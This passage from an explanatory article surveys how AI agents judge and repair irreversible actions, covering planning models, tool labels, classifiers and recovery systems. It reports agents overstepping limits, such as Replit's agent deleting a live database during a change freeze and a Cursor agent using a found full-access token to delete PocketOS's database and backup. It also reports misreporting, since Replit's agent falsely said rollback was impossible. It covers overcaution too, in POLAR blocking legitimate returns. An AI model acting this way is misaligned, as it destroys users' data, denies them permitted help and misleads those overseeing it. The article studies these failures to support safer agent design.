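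Of the 506 actions whose worst-case cost has no limit, 504 come from a single problem about air travel, so they are weaker evidence about planning problems in general than the count suggests. If each action costs 1, the same problem raises the average best-case cost from about 1.1 to 4.5. The median best-case cost is 5 for the 900 weakly reversible actions, while the median worst-case cost is 1 for the 383 actions that have a limit. The lower worst-case median does not mean that a guaranteed reversal costs less than a lucky one, because it leaves out all the actions whose cost has no limit.

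These costs are artificial. Canonaco and colleagues tried three ways of setting them. One counted steps, and the other two assigned higher costs to actions that involve more variables or have more possible outcomes. The classification stayed the same, but the average best-case cost rose from 4.5 with step counting to 17.2 and 19.6 with the other two. A budget of 10 is therefore meaningful only once someone has decided what the costs represent.

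The 813 unclassified actions, 43 per cent of the total, are the most awkward result for an agent that has to decide whether to act. A quick test can settle some questions about cost without a full search. It calculates a minimum cost for returning to any state in which the agent could take the action again. If that minimum exceeds the budget, the agent cannot restore the original state within the budget. With every action costing 1, the test ruled out a reversal within a budget of 1 for 788 of the 1,178 eligible actions, but within a budget of 10 for only 64. If the test does not rule out a reversal, one may or may not be possible within the budget.

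### The answer depends on what the model tracks

None of these proofs establishes which facts a planner's model should include. Cancelling the workshop agent's 400-euro ticket refunds 340 euros, so it counts as fully undoing the purchase only if the model leaves out money.

| What the model tracks | After buying and returning the ticket | Is buying reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has a ticket | The same as before | Yes |
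| The ticket and the account balance | The balance is 60 euros lower | No |
| The ticket and the account history | A purchase and a refund are on record | No, even with a full refund |

The purchase is compensable, but an exact model of this kind has no class for compensable actions. It classifies them as reversible if it omits their lasting effects and as irreversible if it includes those effects.

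The same is true of the email with the wrong date. Suppose the model's only fact about it is *guests have the wrong date*. The email makes this fact true and a correction makes it false again, so the email is reversible. If the model also includes *guests have read the wrong date*, the email is irreversible, because no action can make that fact false.

If an action is irreversible in a simple model, it remains irreversible when variables are added, because any plan that restores every variable in the detailed model also restores the few that the simple model tracks. Chrpa and colleagues' test for irreversible actions relies on this principle. A finding that an action is reversible may not hold once variables are added, so an engineer who leaves variables out can make actions look safer than they are.

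Adding an action to a model can make another action reversible. Eiter and colleagues illustrate their notation with a model in which an agent can put a puppy in water and can dry it with a towel once it is out. Putting the puppy in water is irreversible because the model has no action for taking it out, and adding one would make it reversible. Likewise, a mistaken payment may be irreversible in a model only because nobody listed "ask the recipient to send it back" among the agent's actions.

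A planner may also find reversals nobody intended. If the model includes the organiser's current account but not the savings account, the agent can replace the missing 60 euros with money from savings. Every variable in the model then has its old value, but the organiser is still 60 euros poorer.

Including everything in the state doesn't work either, because no action would be reversible if the state contained a full history of events. Even looking up the venue's free dates would leave a line in its website's log. Whoever chooses the variables has to decide which differences matter, which is much the same judgement as deciding whether a compensation is acceptable. In a planning model, however, somebody makes that judgement before the search begins, and it isn't visible in the result. An impact penalty based on whether the agent can still reach earlier states has the same weakness.

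### Can a separate cost make up for missing variables?

Canonaco and colleagues' use of costs may solve this problem. A modeller could leave the account balance out of the state and give returning the ticket a cost of 60. Buying the ticket would then be reversible within a budget of 60, which is more informative for the organiser than a plain "reversible" or "irreversible".

This works for a single purchase, but losses can build up. If the agent buys and returns ten tickets, it returns to its starting state and each purchase stays within the budget of 60 euros, but the organiser loses 600 euros. A running total would reveal the loss, but if the total is part of the state, buying a ticket becomes irreversible again because nothing brings the total back down. The agent therefore has to keep the total outside the state and check it separately.

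Costs work less well for effects that remain after recovery. Canonaco and colleagues say that costs should reflect the burden of recovery, such as time, resources, risk and the user's effort. That burden doesn't include the lasting effects. Sending a correction to 200 guests takes little time or effort, and a cost based on that burden ignores anything the guests did after reading the wrong date. An engineer could add a charge for the lasting effect, but would first have to quantify it. If the email had revealed a guest's medical details, it would still count as reversible under a large enough budget, however large the finite charge, although no later email could make the details private again.

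A single cost figure also does not distinguish a costly repair from an incomplete one. If restoring a database from a backup and sending a correction each took 60 euros' worth of staff time, a budget of 60 euros would allow both, even though only the correction leaves part of the original action's effect in place.

When an action overwrites a variable that its precondition does not fix, different earlier states lead to the same later one. Airing the room, for example, leaves the door open whether it was open or closed before, so the agent would not know afterwards whether to close it. Canonaco and colleagues prove that costs make no difference here, because the difficulty is knowing which state to restore.

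A report would be more informative if it listed separately what the repair restores, what it costs and what it leaves changed. A planner can also search for incomplete repairs if its goal is any acceptable state rather than the exact earlier one. Let *A(s)* be the set of states that the user would accept in place of the earlier state *s*. An action taken in *s* is compensable within a budget *k* if some policy is then certain to reach a state in *A(s)* at a cost of at most *k*. Finding such a policy is ordinary planning with a cost limit, since planners already handle goals that many states can satisfy.

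The shopping agent had no worst-case limit on the cost of undoing an order, because it had to put the item back in the cart and that could fail any number of times. But a user who regrets the purchase probably doesn't care about the cart and would accept any state without an outstanding order. With that as the goal, the agent can stop once it has cancelled the order, at a cost of 1, or returned the item, at a cost of 10, so the order is compensable within a budget of 10.

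## How can an AI agent tell beforehand whether a step can be taken back?

A planner can prove that an action is reversible only if somebody has described every action to it. An AI agent that works with email accounts, shops and databases usually has only a list of tools, each with a short text about what it does. Each call still has to be classified by whether it can be taken back before the agent makes it. The tool's developer can label the tool in advance, or a program can search a hand-written table of tools and their effects for a way to reverse the call. A language model can also judge each call as it comes up, or the agent can learn from experience which changes never reverse.

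### Labels attached to tools

A developer can label each tool once as read-only, reversible, compensable or irreversible, and the software looks up the label whenever the agent calls the tool. The lookup is instant and gives the same answer every time, and anyone can inspect the labels. Atomix, the system that held back 500 invalid emails, relied on this kind of label. However, the label is fixed for each tool, while reversibility depends on the circumstances in which the agent uses the tool and on what happens afterwards.

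Deleting a file is reversible if a separate copy exists and irreversible otherwise, and the agent's own actions can change whether there is a copy. Suppose the workshop agent is clearing space and deletes the backup of the sign-up list, then the list itself. Either deletion alone would leave one copy, but together they destroy the list.

Whether a step can be taken back also depends on time. An order that the agent can cancel on Monday may have shipped by Wednesday. Before placing the order, the agent therefore has to consider both the cancellation deadline and how soon somebody would notice a mistake. An email that gives a guest the wrong date becomes harder to put right once the guest has bought a train ticket for that day, so the agent can't tell from the tool alone whether a step can be undone.

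A single tool can also work differently depending on its settings, so one label may not fit all its uses. Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software for customers, offers a rollback feature. According to Replit's documentation, a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default. The user can choose to include the development database, which holds test data, but the production database, which the live application uses, needs a separate restore. That restore replaces the current data with the backup's, and a customer who wants the newer data back needs help from Replit's support staff.

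### Searching for a way back before each call

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) keeps the hand-written labels but adds conditions and a search. A person first writes an ontology, here a table of what each tool changes and which tool, if any, could reverse or offset the change. Each entry has a weight *w* of up to 1, which records how confident the writer is in it. The entries come in five kinds, which fit the workshop roughly as follows.

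| Kind of entry | Score | Workshop example |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the change exactly | *w* | Adding a new guest to a list |
| The same tool can reverse it while a condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 | Renaming a file, while the old name is free |
| Another tool compensates for it at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) | Buying the 400-euro ticket, with a loss of 15 per cent |
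| The tool uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Deleting the only sign-up list |
| The effect reaches somebody outside | 0 | Emailing the guests |

When the agent proposes one or more calls, the program goes through them from last to first and looks for a way to take each one back, checking any conditions against the current data. The sequence gets the lowest score of any of its steps. If that score is below 0.80, or the program finds no way to take a call back, it refuses the call.

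The threshold therefore determines whether the program accepts compensation in place of exact reversal. Kang and colleagues examined 979 reverse sequences that the program had accepted. About a third relied on compensation and scored either 0.81 or 0.855. They passed the threshold of 0.80, as exact reversals did, but a threshold of 0.90 would have excluded them all. Because the program scores a sequence by its weakest step, ten ticket purchases that each lose 15 per cent get the same score as one.

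Messages to outsiders score 0 whatever the threshold. The program would let the workshop agent buy the ticket but would stop it from emailing the date to outsiders, whether the date was right or wrong. If the wrong date had already gone out some other way, the program would also block the correction.

Kang and colleagues tested the program on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They ran six language models with and without it, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and business. On the airline tasks, the average reward, which measures task success from 0 to 1, rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the models. Across all three businesses, it rose in only 8 of 18 comparisons. A simpler system built on a registry of compensating actions raised it in 7. For one of the stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, the reward on the retail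 tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. There, the program most often blocked returns and exchanges, which a customer may well want.

The gain on the airline tasks may have little to do with reversibility. In one variant, Kang and colleagues kept only the ontology's entries for actions that another tool can exactly reverse. No airline tool exactly reverses another, so the program refused nearly every change. The reward for the small model Qwen3-8B still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full ontology in the same series of tests. A weak model that often makes wrong changes does better when it is prevented from making any. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the tests measure the program's effect on task success but not its accuracy as a classifier.

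A hand-written ontology can also lead the program to wrongly approve a call that can't be fully undone. This happens if the ontology's writer lists a way to reverse a tool's main effect but forgets that the tool also notifies a supplier.

### Asking a language model

A language model can consider effects that nobody listed, because it reads the call together with the conversation that led to it. Kang and colleagues compared POLAR with a language-model critic that reasons about what the user intends before allowing a change. POLAR earned a higher reward for all six models on the airline tasks, but the critic did better for five of them on the retail tasks and five on the telecoms tasks.

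Models often fail to apply a general rule that they can state correctly. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) tested whether a model can recognise that an action is dangerous when asked, whether it notices the danger in a record of an agent's steps, and whether it avoids the action when it is the agent. Models that correctly answered that a command to delete every file on a computer is dangerous would often overlook such a risk in a record, or run the command themselves. More capable models and specialised reasoning models had the same gap. The paper's remedy was to rewrite the agent's concrete steps as an abstract description, in which a model could identify the risk more easily, and have a separate verifier judge that description.

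Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested whether models foresee an irreversible effect of an action that looks harmless. In 60 small artificial worlds, an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record makes the change it needs impossible. DeepSeek Flash rarely read that record. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-4o-mini read it in a quarter to three quarters of the episodes.

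The first three of those four models could work out the consequence, since after reading the record they almost always gave up the change or attempted it while stating that it would fail. A one-sentence reminder in the rules removed a third to a half of their mistakes. Repeating the reminder on every record removed most of them and worked as well as notes that named exactly what each record would lock. The models seem to have had trouble remembering to ask the question at each step. Time travel is an unusual setting, but ordinary software has similar traps. For example, opening a single-use link looks read-only but uses up the link.

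An agent can also check too late. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent should check that a window seat is free before it cancels the flight. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that some agents took the irreversible step first and only then declined the task, which it calls "post-hoc abstention". The ability to abstain also varied largely independently of the ability to complete tasks, so a model that completes more tasks is not necessarily better at holding back when it should.

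Training can improve a model's forecasts of what an action will do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) examined the turns in which a model working at a command line explicitly predicted the result of its next action, and found that training raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent. More than a fifth were still wrong, and the predictions were about results in general, not specifically about whether an action could be undone.

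Another approach is to have the model look for its own mistakes before it acts. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Ok, 2026) describes a procedure in which the model predicts the intended effect of each action that would change something, then lists specific ways the action could be wrong. It tests each possibility against what it already knows or with further read-only actions, and acts only if it has ruled them all out. For instance, the workshop agent might suspect that the date in its draft is outdated and check the venue's confirmation before sending anything. On difficult tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the procedure's success rate was 14.9 percentage points higher than the best competing method's with the model's extended reasoning on, and 25.2 points higher with it off. The procedure assumes that read-only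 checks are safe, which is false in Zhang's worlds.

A model's answer can also change from one run to the next, whereas a label in a table stays the same, even if it is wrong. Engineers at Cursor, which makes a coding agent, use a language model to decide whether to allow or block some of the agent's actions. They ran each test case repeatedly and looked for mixed results, such as six approvals and four refusals. The cause was usually vague instructions, which they could then make more precise.

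### Learning from the order of events

An agent can also learn about reversibility without any description of its tools, by observing the order in which situations occur. If two situations always occur in the same order, the change between them is probably irreversible. This method comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a glass that falls off a table and shatters, where the intact glass always comes before the broken one. A rubber ball that falls bounces back up, so it is at table height after being on the floor about as often as before.

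*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to estimate whether an action is reversible by training a neural network to predict which of two observations came first. Each pair is drawn from the same recorded run of an agent, no more than a set number of steps apart, and shuffled. The recording shows the true order, so no person has to label anything. If the network gives a probability above a set threshold that the state before an action precedes the state after it, the program treats the action as irreversible.

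The mathematics behind this gives a guarantee in one direction. Suppose an agent takes action *a* in state *s*, which leads to *s′*.

- ***φ*(*s*, *a*)** is the probability that the agent, behaving as it usually does, later returns to *s*.
- ***φ̄*(*s*, *a*)** is the probability that *s* comes after *s′* when a pair of observations contains both, averaged over the possible outcomes *s′*.

Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

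*φ̄*(*s*, *a*) ≥ *φ*(*s*, *a*) / 2

If *φ̄* is 0.05, the agent has at most a 10 per cent chance of returning. A high *φ̄* doesn't show that the agent can return, because the inequality sets no lower limit on *φ*.

A low *φ̄* shows that this agent rarely goes back, but another agent might still be able to. Ruling that out requires an agent that tries every action in every state with probability at least *ρ*. For such an agent, any action that can be reversed within *K* steps has a *φ̄* of at least *ρᴷ*/2, so a lower value proves that the action can't be reversed within *K* steps. This limit soon becomes too small to be useful as *K* grows. In one example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, undoing a push takes 17 moves. If an agent chooses at random among four moves, *φ̄* would have to be below about 3 in 100 billion to prove that a push can't be undone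 within 17 moves. In practice, Grinsztajn and colleagues choose a threshold by experiment.

With a well-chosen threshold, the method worked well in simple simulations. In one, an agent crosses a field to reach a goal, and any grass it steps on turns brown for good. The agent learned to reach the goal without spoiling any grass when a filter rejected actions scoring below 0.2. In another, a program that chose a cart's moves at random from those a similar filter allowed kept a pole balanced on the cart for the full 50,000 steps. The better of two standard learning methods managed 2,801. In Sokoban, only about 1 per cent of actions are irreversible, but roughly half the levels require at least one. An agent penalized for such actions still took them when it had to, and it solved nearly all of the 1,000 levels.

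The threshold needs adjusting for each setting. With a threshold above 0.4, the agent in the field never reached its goal, because the filter rejected too many harmless steps. In another test, an agent moved at random near a cliff for up to 250 steps. Without wind, a threshold of 0.1 kept it safe throughout. With a one-in-ten chance of a gust towards the cliff at each step, it survived for an average of 56 steps at a threshold of 0.1, 80 at 0.3 and 248.5 at 0.4.

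*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for using one threshold everywhere, and the cliff results support this criticism. It also objects that a fixed limit on the distance between the two observations hides longer ways back. In Sokoban, however, Grinsztajn and colleagues got the same performance with limits from 15 to 120 steps, the length of a whole game, though the objection may hold in other settings. *Learning to Undo* replaces the network with a running estimate of how often the agent gets back within a chosen number of steps.

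The typical error is to judge a step irreversible because the agent never happens to reverse it. If the workshop agent always renames a file and never renames it back, the old name always comes first, and renaming looks as irreversible as breaking a glass. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using agents whose behaviour keeps changing and includes some randomness. The opposite error, judging a step reversible when it isn't, can arise if the observations leave out a lasting effect, such as the fee for a refund, just as it can when a planner's model leaves one out.

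The method also needs examples of irreversible actions before it can recognise them. The network in the field experiment was trained on data from an agent that moved at random and presumably trampled a lot of grass. That is acceptable in a simulation, but nobody would let an agent send real emails at random to learn which ones it cannot take back.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). According to Lemkin's posts, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), the agent then wrote that a rollback would not work, stating that rollback did not cover databases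 and that it had destroyed every version of this one.

Both statements were wrong. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's documentation at the time, which The Stack quoted, listed "any database changes" among the things a rollback covered. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about recovery options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with automatic separation of development and production databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

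In the second case, the agent made the opposite error. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which provides software for car rental companies. Aquino (2026) interviewed the founder, Jeremy Crane, in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across login details that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The token allowed every operation, including deletion. The volume had the same name in the test and live systems, Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

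Deleting the volume that held the database also deleted the volume's backup. Someone who checked a moment earlier would have found a backup and could reasonably have classed the deletion as reversible, unless they also checked whether the backup would survive it. In a planner's terms, the action makes two facts false at once, *data exists* and *backup exists*, and the only reverse plan depends on the second. The rental companies lost reservation records and new customer sign-ups, and Crane was still working to restore service thirty hours later.

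An agent that wrongly assumes it can undo an action can lose everything the undo was supposed to protect, all at once. The opposite mistake does less harm each time, but the harm recurs. Before an action, the agent asks the user needless questions and refuses legitimate requests, such as the returns that POLAR blocked. After an action, a recoverable loss can become permanent if the owner believes the agent and gives up. If Lemkin had started again with an empty database, restoring the old one a week later would also have meant replacing or merging a week of new work.

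An engineer can guard against both errors by testing whether a backup can be restored into a separate database before any agent gets access to the real one. The engineer must also check that the agent's permissions do not extend to the backup.

### How often are agents' actions irreversible?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated how often agents take irreversible actions in actual use. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public interface, and Claude classified each one from its context, including the preceding conversation. About 8,000 of the calls, or 0.8 per cent, appeared irreversible.

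Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. The category therefore includes some actions that a correction could compensate for, and the figure does not distinguish an email with a wrong date from one that leaks a medical record. It may also include tests and simulations that had no real effect, because Claude could not distinguish them from actual use. Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying data because of privacy rules, but they validated the classifications against internal data where they could.

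The figure may also understate how often an agent's job includes an irreversible step. The sample consists of single calls, so a programming job with hundreds of small edits counts for more than a short task that ends in a payment. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. If every call had the same independent chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one irreversible call. Judging calls in isolation can also miss damage that builds up over several steps, as when an agent deletes a backup in one call and the original in another. The data come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have since taken on longer and more varied work.

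If only about 0.8 per cent of calls are irreversible, accuracy alone is a poor measure of a classifier. A program that called every action reversible would be right 99.2 per cent of the time but would never prevent any harm. A classifier that was right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of action would catch 76 of the 80 irreversible calls in every 10,000 and miss four. It would also raise false alarms about roughly 496 of the 9,920 reversible calls, so only about one warning in eight would be correct.

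## How well do AI agents repair their own mistakes?

Even when an agent knows in advance which steps are reversible, it or the software around it still has to work out what has already happened, find a repair for each step and carry out the repairs in a workable order. Several recent systems manage this in simulations, and they seem to do best when ordinary software keeps the record of past actions. None of the tests involved a real airline, customer or colleague who had already acted on the mistake.

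### Three operations called "undo"

Developers use the word "undo" for three operations that repair different things:

- **Restoring the agent's context:** the software cuts the context back to an earlier point, which changes nothing outside the agent.
- **Restoring a system the operator controls:** the software puts back files, database records or cloud settings.
- **Repairing effects on outside parties:** the agent cancels a booking or corrects an email, which usually only compensates for the original action.

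*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) groups several systems as ways to make an agent's actions reversible. One of them, ReAgent, reverses reasoning steps, while AgentRewind returns a long-running agent to an earlier checkpoint. Neither operation by itself recalls a sent message or refunds a payment.

Restoring only the context can cause a new mistake. If the workshop agent's context goes back to a point before it emailed the 200 guests, the agent has no record of the emails and may send them all again.

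### Repairs from a plan or from a log

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies the saga to agents by pairing each operation with a compensating one. A language model turns the user's request into a plan and refines it until it meets the requirements. After a person approves the plan, the model converts it into code that includes the compensations. As the code runs, a separate agent checks the results against the task's constraints. If a step fails, the software runs the stored compensations in reverse order.

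In an ordinary saga, a programmer writes the compensations. Here a language model writes the code, chooses the compensating operation for each tool and works out what information to pass to it. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, point out that it can make a mistake in any of these. Their own system, RAC, lets the agent choose its steps as it goes along and adds a layer of software between the agent and its tools:

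1. The software logs the start, result and any error of every tool call.
2. If a call fails for a reason that looks temporary, the software tries again.
3. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for an alternative tool.
4. If there is no working alternative, it reconstructs from the log what the agent has done and compensates for the actions in reverse order.
5. It adds a report of the failure and the repairs to the agent's context, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

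The software uses the log to determine which actions need compensation and in what order. It takes the compensations themselves from the developer's settings or the tool's description, and if neither lists one, it prompts a language model to suggest one. Most of the tests used the language model for this, so the recovery they measured still depended partly on the model.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with an ordinary agent that chose one step at a time. On τ²-bench's simulated customer-service tasks, RAC succeeded in 97 per cent of airline runs, 100 per cent of retail runs and 99 per cent of telecoms runs. SagaLLM succeeded in 97, 98 and 100 per cent, and the ordinary agent in 82, 90 and 45 per cent. A run also counts as a success if the agent hands the customer over to a person without leaving side effects. SagaLLM completed only 2 per cent of the telecoms tasks itself,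 while RAC completed 99 per cent.

Perera and colleagues also ran five planning tasks from another benchmark, REALM-Bench, three times each. Nearly every run succeeded, but SagaLLM used between 52,000 and 250,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per task, while RAC used 9,000 to 33,000. The task descriptions mention everything that might go wrong, so they added three tasks with failures that the agent had not been told to expect.

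| Unexpected failure | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

SagaLLM did badly because an unexpected failure makes it plan again, and each new plan can require it to compensate for steps of the old one. In an extra run of the second task with no limit on effort, it made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used 5 million tokens before it gave up. In a simulation, these compensations waste only computing time, but a real airline might charge for every cancellation.

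The comparison is small, and the developers of one of the systems ran it. SagaLLM's published code failed for them, so they tested a modified version. Their results for RAC on one REALM-Bench task are also inconsistent, with three successes out of three in one table and one out of three in another. Even with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, none of the systems passed the hardest task, flight booking, in any of three runs.

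RAC also treats any tool for which it can't find a compensation as having no side effects, even if the tool's action is irreversible. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because raising an error for every such tool would block harmless operations such as printing text. But if the workshop agent had deleted the only sign-up list, RAC would skip the deletion during a rollback, just as it would skip a lookup of the venue's free dates. A label that distinguished read-only tools from irreversible ones would prevent this.

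### Never leaving the system worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe agents that repair faults in cloud services. Such an agent often has to try a repair without knowing whether it will work, and a bad attempt can turn a small fault into a large one. STRATUS therefore measures how serious the fault is before and after each attempt. The severity of a state *s* is

*μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L*

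where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service agreements, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the *w*s are weights. If the whole system crashes, the severity is infinite. An attempt goes as follows:

1. The repair agent records the current state and its severity.
2. It runs up to 20 commands. The software puts each one on a stack, together with the earlier state of whatever the command changed.
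3. The agent measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes commit.
4. Otherwise, an undo agent works down the stack, restoring the latest change first, and the repair agent can try something else.

In one example, the severity starts at 15. The agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it, which raises the severity to 30. The undo agent then brings it back to 15. Chen and colleagues prove that the severity after any finished attempt is never higher than at the start. The proof assumes that the undo is exact and that only one agent changes the system at a time. To keep the undo exact, STRATUS rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

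The guarantee covers the system's state between attempts, but customers also use the service during them. In another example, an upgrade temporarily stops a service and raises the severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11. This temporary rise doesn't violate the guarantee, although a customer who tried to place an order at that moment may have gone elsewhere. The severity score also covers only alerts, service agreements and machines. If a command damaged customers' records without setting off an alert, the severity would stay the same and the change would commit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is impractical for some changes, including interactions with outside systems.

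STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two sets of test problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Chen and colleagues credit much of this to the agent's freedom to undo a failed attempt and try again. Little independent evidence exists on how such agents perform in real use. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, every report from a working cloud service comes from the operator that built the agent.

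Limiting what an agent can do may prevent more harm than repairing damage afterwards. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, Bindschaedler (2026) limits agents to seven kinds of repair action, each with a stated way to retry, reverse or compensate for it. A small trusted program checks every action first and blocks irreversible ones unless a person authorises them. In simulations, these limits cut the share of incidents in which the agent caused harm from 77 to 4 per cent. In experiments on running test applications, they cut it from 90 per cent to zero.

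In records from Alibaba, even a simple restart of one service typically affected 8 services and could affect as many as 177. Bindschaedler notes that a reversible action can still do harm before anyone reverses it.

### Showing what a rollback cannot restore

TaskVM, the system in *Task-State Governance*, operates graphical applications for a user. For each part of a task, it displays the value the user wants, the values that must not change, and what the application currently shows. A separate verifier checks new screenshots before TaskVM marks a task as complete, so the agent's own claim of success is not enough.

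When the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM prepares a reversal or a compensation for each completed action. Before it starts, it previews which steps it would restore and flags any effects it cannot repair. In the workshop example, TaskVM might propose renaming the file back and sending the guests a correction, and warn that the sign-up list is gone.

In an automated test of 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly on the screen and 17 for one that planned first. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent. When a task required restoring an earlier state, TaskVM succeeded in 4 of 6 attempts, and the other agents failed in all 8 of theirs. They had no restore command, so this result mainly shows the value of having one.

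Thirty-seven people also tried TaskVM and a chat interface, both of which replayed recorded runs of an agent. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat interface. Eleven used rollback in TaskVM, and two used it in the chat interface. But participants' own corrections succeeded equally often, in 18 of 35 cases with each interface. The study did not test TaskVM's preview separately from the rest of the interface.

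### When the user changes the request

An agent may also have to undo work that was correct when it did it. Suppose an agent has sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner, and the user then asks for an outdoor barbecue. Zhai and colleagues use their four classes of action to decide how far back the agent should go:

1. A language model checks whether each compensable or irreversible action so far still fits the new request.
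2. The software finds the earliest one that doesn't and cuts the agent's context back to just before it.
3. It reverses or compensates for every later action that changed something, as well as for the conflicting one.
4. The agent makes a new plan from that point.

The agent keeps its earlier research and drafts, whereas a full restart would undo them too. Zhai and colleagues tested the method on three simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. They made 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, 144 for each of seven methods, and a second copy of the model scored the results from 1 to 5. A wasted step is one the agent took before the change and then discarded. The main results were as follows.

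| Method | Quality | Wasted steps | Repair actions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the new request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Rolls back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Restarts from the beginning | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 116,600 |
| Follows the new request but repairs nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignores the new request | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 110,000 |

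Rolling back to the earliest conflict was about as good as a full restart, since the difference in quality could easily be due to chance. It needed fewer repairs, which would matter to the people receiving the cancellations and corrections, but it used 17 per cent more tokens.

The difference in wasted steps depends heavily on the design of the test. The new request always came immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it. The method therefore had about one step to discard, while a restart also discarded the eight or more steps before it. In a separate simulation with a scripted stand-in for the language model, the new request came after all the compensable and irreversible actions. The method still wasted fewer steps than a restart (2.10 versus 7.67), but its advantage was smaller.

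The quality results did not carry over well to another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The method scored 2.07, compared with 2.48 for restarting and 2.08 for ignoring the new request. Repairing the old work does little good if the model cannot then make a sensible new plan.

### Does reversibility limit flexibility?

Zhai and colleagues conclude from their theory that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". Under their cost principle, an agent must give something up to compensate for a compensable action that conflicts with the new request, and it cannot fully satisfy the request if the conflicting action is irreversible. The proof shows that both statements follow from the definitions of the classes, so no experiment could have contradicted them. The principle is still a useful reminder that a better model cannot unsend an email, and that developers may gain more by adding a cancellation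 function to a tool than by improving the model.

They also propose a way to estimate these costs before a task begins. Let *ρ* be the share of the available tools that are read-only or reversible. In a run of *n* actions, they claim, the expected number of actions with an unavoidable cost is at least

*(1 − ρ) × n*

This holds only if the agent calls all its tools equally often, or calls the irreversible ones more often. Suppose it has four tools, for searching, editing a draft, sending email and making payments. Half of them, email and payments, are irreversible, so the formula predicts at least 10 irreversible actions in a run of 20. But an agent might search 12 times, edit 6 times, send one email and make one payment. Only the email and the payment could cause harm that can't be fully undone, and only if they conflicted with the new request.

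A better estimate would use *q*, the share of calls that go to compensable or irreversible tools, and *c*, the share of those calls that conflict with the new request. The expected number of conflicting calls to these tools is *n × q × c*. If two of 20 calls go to such tools and one of the two conflicts, this gives 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. Unlike *ρ*, *q* and *c* are not known before the task begins.

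Zhai and colleagues prove that rolling back to the earliest conflict is the cheapest choice, but they compare it only with other strategies that discard everything after a certain point. Suppose the workshop agent emails the guests the wrong room and then buys the speaker's ticket. When the organiser points out the mistake, an agent using their method would return the ticket, lose 60 euros, and presumably buy it again. Sending a correction and keeping the ticket would be cheaper.

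The published procedure also compensates for actions in the order they were taken, whereas a saga starts with the latest. This made no difference in the main tests, because there was at most one action to compensate for. In a longer job, the procedure could add books back to the stock count before anyone has unpacked them.

### Doing the same thing twice

An agent can repeat an action by accident if it never learns that the first attempt worked. For example, a payment service charges a customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees only an error, so it tries again, and the customer pays twice.

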